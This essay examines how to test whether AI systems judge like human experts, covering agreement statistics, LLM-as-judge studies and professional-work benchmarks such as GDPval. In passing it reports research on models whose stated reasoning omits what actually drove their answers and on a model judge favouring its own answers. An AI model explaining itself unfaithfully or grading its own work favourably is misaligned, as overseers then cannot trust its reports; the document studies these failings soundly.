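Averaging may help less when the panel is made up of several expert roles played by one model, as in *Scalable Delphi*. It helped Goldberg's psychologists because much of their error was random and differed from one person to the next. Five roles played by one model rely on the same training, and probably share many of the same mistakes.

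### Copies of one named professional

Some companies now sell copies of a particular person's judgement. Emory University's Goizueta Business School describes one made with a product called the Tacit Object Modeler. It copies how Caroline Collins, a primary care physician at Emory, decides whether to prescribe drugs such as Ozempic for weight loss. Collins first names the factors that matter, usually seven to twelve for this kind of decision. The software then presents a series of invented patients, including some for whom the factors conflict, and learns from her answers. After several hours, the resulting "digital twin" should be ready to give other doctors a second opinion.

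Businesses have also tried to copy expert judgement. *How 3 companies are using AI to mimic expert judgement* (Kenny and Moser, 2024) describes a venture capital firm that wanted help with the first screening of investments, and a satellite data company that assesses the credit risk of small farmers.

The procedure for Collins's twin is close to Goldberg's, and Goldberg's results are a reason to question how the twin's makers judge success. They want the twin to agree with Collins in at least the high 90s percent of cases. But Goldberg's models were useful because they disagreed with the psychologists when the psychologists strayed from their usual policies. If Collins sometimes answers the same case differently on different days, as most experts do, a twin that matched every answer would also copy the lapses. Agreement also cannot show that the decisions are good for patients. To find that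 out, someone would have to follow up the people who did and did not get the drug.

One clear advantage of a twin over a general system is that users know whose opinion they are getting. Collins and Karl Kuhnert, the Emory professor who leads the work, insist that a doctor must stay in charge, because the twin's factors may leave out something relevant about a patient. That safeguard is weakest in rural areas without specialists, where they most hope to use the twin. A family doctor who needs a rheumatologist's twin to recognise lupus may not know which missing detail would have changed the rheumatologist's mind.

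### Whether tacit knowledge can be copied

Tacit knowledge affects what experts decide, and a system can learn from those decisions even if the experts can't explain them. Goldberg's psychologists did not have to describe their weights. Nor did anyone tell the network which features of a knee X-ray go with pain. The objection that the most valuable part of an expert's judgement is tacit, and so will never reach the machine, works well against MYCIN, whose builders could only use what specialists managed to say, but much less well against these other methods.

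This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it assumes that the data include everything the expert responds to. Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that the data often don't. The average value of $C$ was 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, which suggests that people in the second case were using information the researchers had not recorded. A radiologist who has met the patient may have noticed weight loss or a hoarse voice, and more training on the scans alone will not recover that.

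The reply also concerns only the answers, and as with Kobe's translations, good answers do not show what produced them. Goldberg noted that regressions predict clinicians' judgements well but are probably a poor account of how clinicians think.

The problem is easier to overlook with language models because they offer reasons for their answers. When a doctor asked MYCIN to justify its advice, the program could show the rules that had produced it. A language model's explanation is more text from the same process that produced the answer, and it may not describe that process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how one model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as a school textbook would.

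Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also give a full and sensible explanation that leaves out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. One model mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and another in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

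Human experts have the same weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and said they chose it for its quality. A radiologist's account of why a spot looked harmless may be no more accurate. But colleagues can question the radiologist, and they know from years of experience how radiologists go wrong. It is safer to treat a language model's stated reasons as claims about the patient, which a doctor can check against the scan and the notes, than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

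## How to test whether a system judges like an expert

A system's explanation may not show how it reached an answer, so most tests of machine expertise judge the answers themselves. They compare them with one expert's answers, a panel's answers, rival work that experts judge without knowing who made it, or what happened later. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on another, so "expert level" means little until we know which one the testers used.

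### The four yardsticks

The easiest test is to measure how often the system agrees with one expert. If a radiologist has already read 200 lung scans, developers can run the system on the same scans and count the matches. This is the right test for a tool that copies one person, such as the Emory physician's digital twin, but it measures skill poorly because a system that avoided the radiologist's lapses would score worse than one that repeated them.

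A panel evens out lapses of that kind, but not the mistakes that all its members make, and a majority verdict hides how much they disagreed. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42 percent of marks fell within one point of the answer's mean. A system could therefore miss the panel's average by three points and still be no further off than several qualified graders.

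In a blinded preference test, an expert compares two pieces of work without knowing who made them and picks the better one. This suits work with no single right answer, such as reports and treatment plans. OpenAI used it for GDPval, which compares models' work with professionals'. But a preference only ranks the two pieces, and both may contain the same dangerous error. A busy expert comparing two long reports may also reward what looks convincing, as people with limited time did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

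Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result or an unpaid loan, are the only yardstick that can show the experts to be wrong. On the first two, a system loses marks for being right where the experts are mistaken. But outcomes arrive slowly, are missing for many cases and partly reflect what doctors did. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was correct. If a patient with an estimated 10 percent risk turns out to have cancer, the estimate may still have been correct.

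### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

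Suppose two experts each say yes to 50 of 100 cases and agree on 80. By chance, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the cases and both would say no in another 0.25, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means the experts achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two radiologists each flag 10 scans out of 100, but never the same ones. They agree on the other 80, which both call clear. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. A developer who reported only "80 percent agreement" would omit that the two never agreed on a suspicious scan.

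For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a correlation or a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Correlation does not detect leniency. If a system gives every exam two points more than the examiner does, its scores correlate perfectly with the examiner's, but it can pass candidates who should fail.

### Why 100 percent is the wrong target

Disagreement among experts limits how often any system can agree with them. Suppose each radiologist is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. Two of them will both be right in 64 percent of cases and both be wrong in 4 percent, so they agree in 68 percent. A system as good as a radiologist would also agree with each of them 68 percent of the time, and a system that was never wrong would agree with each only 80 percent of the time. The useful comparison is therefore with how often experts agree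 with each other. A system can exceed that figure simply by being more consistent than they are, as Goldberg's models were.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. Suppose 10 scans in 100 show a kind of cancer that radiologists have not learned to recognise, and a system has been trained on radiologists' opinions. Both the radiologists and the system classify these scans as clear, so they agree on all ten and are wrong each time. A better system that caught the ten cancers would agree with the radiologists on ten fewer scans.

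The same problem arises when models check other models. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five models as judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They warn that judges that share a bias can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. They used agreement among the models only to decide which judges were worth having an expert check, and no expert had yet graded the coach's answers.

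### Could the system stand in for a human rater?

In practice, people often want to know whether they can use a system in place of one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. An annotator is a person who labels or scores cases. The test has six steps:

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 cases, and so does the system.
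2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each case, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the system, and what share gave the same answer as the person set aside.
3. Let $\rho_{sys}$ be the proportion of cases in which the system's share is at least as high as the person's, and $\rho_{hum}$ the proportion in which the person's share is at least as high as the system's. Ties count towards both.
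4. A significance test checks whether $\rho_{sys} > \rho_{hum} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the system is than the person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for the extra false positives that come from running several tests.
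6. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of people against whom the system succeeds. If it is at least 0.5, the system passes.

Suppose three radiologists and a system read 100 scans. The system matches the second and third radiologists better than the first does on 10 scans, the first matches them better on 18, and the other 72 are ties. Ties count for both, so $\rho_{sys}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{hum}$ is 0.90. The system only has to beat 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and does so by a statistically significant margin (p is about 0.01). If the comparisons with the other two radiologists come out the same way, the system passes with a winning rate of 1, even though every radiologist matched their colleagues better than it did. A pass against experts therefore means that the system is not much worse than they are, allowing for its lower cost.

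Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no questions and other fixed categories, the ideal system under this test always gives the majority answer. A system that correctly contradicts the majority therefore scores lower for doing so, as it would in any comparison with a panel's majority.

They tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human labels, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results were often uneven within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on features of colour, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on features of shape, such as an irregular border. A single verdict on the whole task would have hidden this difference. Kahneman and Klein described the same pattern in people and called it fractionated expertise.

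A later version of the test doesn't need the same people to label every case. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw three human labels for each case, replace one with the model's, and measure how much agreement among the three changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10 percent. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model.

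One of these datasets, a set of everyday photographs, had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. People were right 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate raters, at least where most people get the answer right.

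The test works much less well where people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a kappa-like scale. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### A trial on German law exams

Nagl and colleagues applied the original test to German law exams, in which a candidate has to find the governing rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and reach a conclusion. For each of 15 newly written cases, they took one solution from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a model, making 45 in total. Three graders from a pool of five reviewed each solution blind, and the person who wrote the case added a fourth, unblinded review. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the same solutions with the same ten-part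 marking scheme.

The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the blind reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60, the same as in the worked example above. It missed the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks were typically 23.9 points apart. The replacement test was also needed because the average of three graders is easier to match than any one of them.

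Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed on human-written solutions, each by succeeding against three of the five reviewers. A second version of the test used the case author's mark as the only reference. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, but its rate on model-written ones was zero.

The passes are weak evidence because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The drop on model-written work deserves more attention, since it appeared for all six models. People mostly want automatic graders for the output of other models, so passing on human-written exams matters less.

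### Models that rate work as experts do

Two studies of research proposals and reports found that a model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), an automated system turned ideas for AI research into experiments and written reports. Fifty people recruited online, all with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI, each compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68 percent of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other on 58 percent. Its choice matched the majority's on 8 of the 10 pairs.

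With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the model's 68 percent agreement with the experts runs from 54 to 80 percent, so its lead over the experts may be luck. The experts' 58 percent agreement with each other is also low. In a forced choice between two reports in random order, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 58 percent corresponds to a kappa of only 0.16. If we assume the experts are equally accurate and independent, as in the radiologist example, each would pick the report favoured by expert opinion as a whole about 70 percent of the time. A judge that always picked that report would then agree with individual experts about 70 percent of the time, so the model's 68 percent is close to the highest score we could expect.

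*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to score 72 research ideas from 12 areas of AI on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts did not know which of six systems had produced each idea. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The weakest of the five models tested reached 0.43. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

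### Models that judged differently from specialists

A large comparison in medicine had a more mixed result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions. Then 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which answer. They made 1,156 comparisons, judging accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking, and completeness.

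The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, though by a smaller margin.

That lead warrants caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead on accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the rest. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is enough time to see that one answer is fuller but often too little to look up a dose. Every system did better on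 accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

Feng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues that found the opposite, with general models ahead of specialised tools including OpenEvidence. Its 12 reviewers, all at one institution, scored each answer separately on a four-point scale, and the questions came from a hospital system's version of ChatGPT. Both studies used clinicians as reviewers and real questions, so changing the cases, the experts and the form of the comparison can reverse a ranking.

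The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers, also without being told who had written them. They usually agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Judge | Average tau with the physicians' ranking |
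|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| All three models as a jury | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |

GPT-5.5 did worst because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked those answers last on all five qualities. The other low figures are harder to interpret. With four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. Two physicians who rated the same pair were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about 75 percent of the time, but their agreement was weaker by weighted kappa, at only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of checking.

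Models can also rank work much as experts do and still mark it too generously. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment network, from grocery shops (low risk) to betting (high risk). Each model then scored all five explanations ten times, on a scale up to 10. Twenty-six experts from a payment company also scored the explanations, without knowing which model had written each one. The models ranked the explanations in largely the same order as the experts, but their scores were 0.46 points higher on average. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanation 0.01 points lower than the experts did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own 1.14 points higher. Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced the average gap only slightly, to 0.43 points.

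A judge that scores drafts half a point too high can still choose the best of five. It is less suitable for deciding whether a draft is good enough to use, because the extra half point may give a weak draft a passing score.

Wang and colleagues also checked the models' judgements against four years of data on fraud, disputed payments and refunds. Each model had placed 15 merchant categories on a five-step risk scale. The rank correlations with the data were 0.77 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok 4 and 0.56 for GPT-5.1. The fifth model's correlation of 0.49 was not statistically significant. The experts had rated GPT-5.1's explanation second best, almost level with Claude's, but its placements came fourth. Fifteen categories are too few to make much of this difference, and a good explanation doesn't guarantee a correct placement. Still, an expert panel reading the well-written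 explanations would have had little warning that GPT-5.1's placements matched the data less closely than Claude's.

### What could account for the difference

The choice of model cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5.5 tracked experts on research reports but contradicted them on clinical answers. The difference was that its own work was among the clinical answers it judged. Artiles and colleagues compared ideas chosen by Claude, Gemini, their own method and random selection, so GPT-5.5 had no entry to favour. In the expert comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had generated all 72 ideas. If it overrated its own work, all the scores would have risen together and the correlation would have stayed the same. Neither of these favourable studies could therefore have detected a model's bias towards its own work, which did the most damage in the clinical study.

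The studies also use different statistics. A correlation of 0.59 is compatible with any amount of leniency, so Wang and colleagues could detect leniency only by comparing the scores themselves. The judges' settings also differed. Feng and colleagues ran their models with minimal reasoning, while Liu and colleagues used a very high reasoning setting for GPT-6 Astra. The subject may matter too. A model can assess much of an AI research proposal from the text, but judging whether an answer is useful in a clinic depends partly on experience that physicians seldom write down.

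Models and experts may agree partly because they make the same errors. Liu and colleagues had short descriptions of ideas expanded into detailed plans, with the core ideas unchanged. The model judges' scores for soundness then rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 for their main system, while scores for importance fell slightly. The physicians also gave longer answers higher marks, and models and physicians agreed most closely on completeness, where both tended to favour length. Longer answers are often more complete, but a judge that only counted words would also have agreed with the physicians some of the time.

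No study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. But the evidence for self-preference is strong enough to act on, and self-preference is easy to avoid by never letting a model judge a contest that includes its own work.

### Checking a claim of "expert level"

Anyone who meets such a claim can test it with four questions.

1. **Which experts?** It matters how many there were, whether they specialise in the cases they judged, and who recruited them. It matters even more how often they agreed with each other. If their kappa was below about 0.2, matching them proves little.
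2. **Which cases?** They should resemble the ones the system will meet in use, including rare and ambiguous ones, and should not have been available to the system in training. An automatic grader for model-written work needs a test on model-written work.
3. **Which reference standard?** For agreement with people, the figure to ask for is agreement between experts on the same cases. For a blinded preference, it helps to know how long the experts spent and whether the winning answers were simply longer. For outcomes, the main question is how many cases had none.
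4. **What information did each side have?** A radiologist who sees only the scan lacks the patient's history, and a model that reads a written summary has the benefit of someone else's examination. In the German law study, the model graded with a reference solution in front of it, which is easier than judging an argument unaided.

For a lung-scan system, a claim that answers all four questions might read: "On 500 consecutive scans from two hospitals that supplied no training data, the system's verdicts matched biopsy or two-year follow-up results as often as the verdicts of six chest radiologists who had the same scans and notes." This is more specific than "expert level", so a hospital could check it.

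## Where systems match experts and where they fall short

Published claims are rarely that specific. One of the better ones concerns office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared seven AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. In autumn 2025, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By April 2026, the best figure was about 85 percent. Yet around the start of November 2026, the best of a newer group of models scored only 11 and 12 percent on two other tests of professional work. The tests use different tasks and different criteria for success.

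### Office work with a clear brief

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Within them, it chose the occupations that earn the most in total and are done mostly on a computer. These include lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work. In one example from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual for handling reservations, using the notes and screenshots supplied.

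The blind grading covers 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Experts from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, whereas the physicians in the OpenEvidence survey typically spent about two minutes. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

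The figure usually quoted is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives figures for several later models.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
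| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Gaps of two or three points between models probably mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells at a higher price as a more accurate model, scored 82.3 percent, slightly below the standard version.

### What "wins or ties" measures

It is tempting to read 50 percent as the point where a model equals a professional, and the poster does call it the parity line. But ties count in the model's favour. Suppose two people are equally good and graders call a share $t$ of their contests a tie. Each person wins half of the rest, so each one's rate of wins or ties is

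$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If a fifth of comparisons are ties and ties count as wins, a system exactly as skilled as the experts would score 60 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity in 2025 than its score of 47.6 percent suggests. GPT-5.5 is safely past parity, because it won more often than it lost unless about 70 percent or more of its comparisons were ties. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids the problem by listing wins alone as a separate measure.

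The rate only compares the model's work with one professional's, so even a high rate does not measure the share of a job that the model could do. Graders also differed, with two experts agreeing on 71 percent of judgements.

The rate also doesn't show how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts the work on which GPT-5 had lost. In 23 percent of ratings, these experts thought the model's work was better than the professional's. In about half, they thought it was usable but weaker. In the other 29 percent or so, they called it bad or catastrophic. About 3 percent of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60 percent of its comparisons, so about two in every hundred of its attempts would have been catastrophic if used. The study didn't rate the professionals' losing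 work in the same way, so we can't tell whether people make such errors less often.

Presentation affected the early scores too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports the win rates by file format:

| Format of the finished work | Claude Opus 4.1's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint | 48% |

GPT-5 managed only 22 percent on plain-text tasks, where language models might be expected to do best. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that these tasks came from different occupations than the other tasks, which may partly explain the result. But they also found that Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, which can't help much in a text file. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating but lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.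 Prompting it to inspect its files removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. So some of the gap between models and professionals in 2025 had little to do with judgement, and the same may be true of some of the progress since then.

### What happened to the comparison after April

GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent appears to be the latest figure of this kind. When OpenAI launched its next family of models in July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, which uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ in a share of contests equal to

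$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, had an Elo rating of 1,748, compared with 1,494 for GPT-5.5. The 254-point difference means that Sol should beat GPT-5.5 about 81 percent of the time. Sol probably does at least as well as GPT-5.5 against professionals, but its win rate against them cannot be calculated from these ratings, which cover only models.

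OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September without a GDPval result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is what GDPval was meant to measure.

The company still uses the benchmark, however. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, compares GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with changes in how businesses use OpenAI's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where the model had improved more also tended to shift more of their usage to the most advanced models. The correlation was 0.34 across only 19 departments, which could easily be chance,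 so this is weak evidence that GDPval scores track how useful people find a model at work.

### Longer and messier assignments

GDPval's tasks come with everything the model needs and a clear statement of what to produce. At work, finding the right information and deciding what to produce are often a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing details about where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

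Three more recent benchmarks use tasks closer to real assignments. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, runs APEX-Agents, which gives models tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours. Mercor publishes the current scores in *APEX Benchmarks*. Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations, describes its tax benchmark in *DAYJOB* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis built the third, *GDPx*, with 14 specialist data companies. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 appears in all three rankings.

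| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour work in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 75.5% |
| DAYJOB: Tax, October 2026 | 50 tax assignments | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 10.8% |
| GDPx, early November 2026 | 206 tasks in 11 fields | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 8.2% |

The same model can thus look competent or hopeless. All three rankings compare models only with each other. They include no score for human professionals, who might not reach 100 percent themselves, so neither 10.8 percent nor 75.5 percent shows how close the model is to an expert.

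A model can get most of the work right and still score very low on DAYJOB, because an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95 percent of the criteria that tax experts wrote for the assignment. In an invented example where each assignment has 40 criteria, an attempt can miss only two. A model that met each criterion 87.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 11 percent of assignments, close to the 10.8 percent that Sonnet 5.5 achieved. A model that met each one 97 percent of the time would pass about 88 percent. A tax adviser who had to work from the same files without asking the client anything might also fail often. The strict threshold is still reasonable for tax, where one wrong entry can spoil a return.

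SemiAnalysis wanted GDPx to be hard, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present the top score of 12 percent as proof that it tests models at the frontier. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, and they think GDPval is wrong to pick occupations by their share of the economy. Their approach makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models. It is less suitable for finding where systems match experts, because GDPx leaves out government work, one of the areas where the strongest models were already close to professionals on GDPval in 2025.

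*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result makes it harder to blame all the low scores on strict pass marks.

### The question the client did not ask

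One DAYJOB assignment shows what can go wrong. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The AI agent correctly told Anna that she qualifies on either date.

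But Anna stops qualifying for the exclusion at the end of August 2027. If the sale falls through and finding another buyer takes until the autumn, she could lose all of it. A good adviser would mention this even though she asked only about two dates. OpenAI's Astra overlooked the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Claude Opus caught it in all five.

Five attempts are a small sample, since a model that caught the deadline 45 percent of the time would still miss it in all five about once in 20. Even so, the misses look more systematic than random. Running Astra again would probably not have helped Anna, but asking a different model would have.

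Opus also made mistakes. It told a separating couple that they were not legally married and so should keep their retirement accounts separate. Surge AI says the plan rested on an unverified assumption, and a human adviser would have asked the couple whether they were married.

In another assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log in the files shows its field crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in the others. This is difficult to catch because the client has given no reason to look for it, and a single assignment can include more than a hundred files.

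### Diagnosis and forecasting

In diagnosis, as in GDPval, someone has usually written up the case before the model sees it. In the *Science* study, led by Harvard researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview (released in September 2024) at least matched attending physicians on emergency cases. The study also covered choosing tests and managing cases, which are harder to mark because a final diagnosis can't show whether a test was worth its cost and risk.

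This result is stronger evidence of expert-level performance than any score in the table of newer benchmarks, because doctors faced the same cases, but the model tested is now two years old. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 percent in OpenAI's July comparison and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 percent, so models are still improving quickly. Like MYCIN's test, neither result can show how well a system would do if it had to get the facts from a frightened patient.

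Forecasts can be scored against what happens, without human graders. If a model gives an event a 0.8 probability, a forecaster gives it 0.6 and it happens, their Brier penalties are 0.04 and 0.16. But one event is very weak evidence that the model is better. If its true advantage averages 0.02 per question and the difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.15, it would take about 225 questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. The questions also have to concern events after the model's training ended, because the answers to earlier ones may be in its training data.

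Matching experts at forecasting is not always much of an achievement. The experts Tetlock studied did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting, so a system could match them and still be useless. For questions such as sea-level rise over many decades, the outcome will be known too late to help anyone choose between a model and an expert panel.

### What separates strong results from weak ones

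The clearest difference between tasks where systems match experts and tasks where they fall short is whether someone has already stated the problem. GPT-5 did worse when the request was shortened and nothing else changed, which is better evidence than comparing two benchmarks with different tasks and pass marks. Anna's case shows the same weakness in a much newer model. Task length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Win rates on GDPval in 2025 fell steadily as tasks got longer, but the best models score around 75 percent on APEX-Agents, where tasks also take hours. Long tasks probably cause trouble partly because they leave more for the model to work out.

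Performance also depends on whether the model has the necessary facts. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private information or conversation with other people. In the lung scan example, that would exclude the hoarse voice that a radiologist noticed when meeting the patient. The 84.9 percent therefore applies to the part of professional work that can be written down. The size of that part will vary a lot between jobs, and the benchmark cannot measure it.

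The benchmark results here don't support the idea that systems also do better where mistakes show up quickly. The idea is plausible because a programmer can run the code and see it fail, and developers can use the same check in training, whereas Anna might not discover her adviser's omission until 2027. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on Mercor's software benchmark, 61.8 percent on its accounting benchmark and 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents, which is not the order that speed of feedback would predict. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place overall in late November despite being bad at software engineering. Different benchmarks are not equally hard, so these results can't rule the idea out.

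Rare, expensive errors affect whether a system is good enough to use more than they affect its score. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the average cost when an expert reviews a model's work and redoes the task if the work is not good enough:

$$C = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

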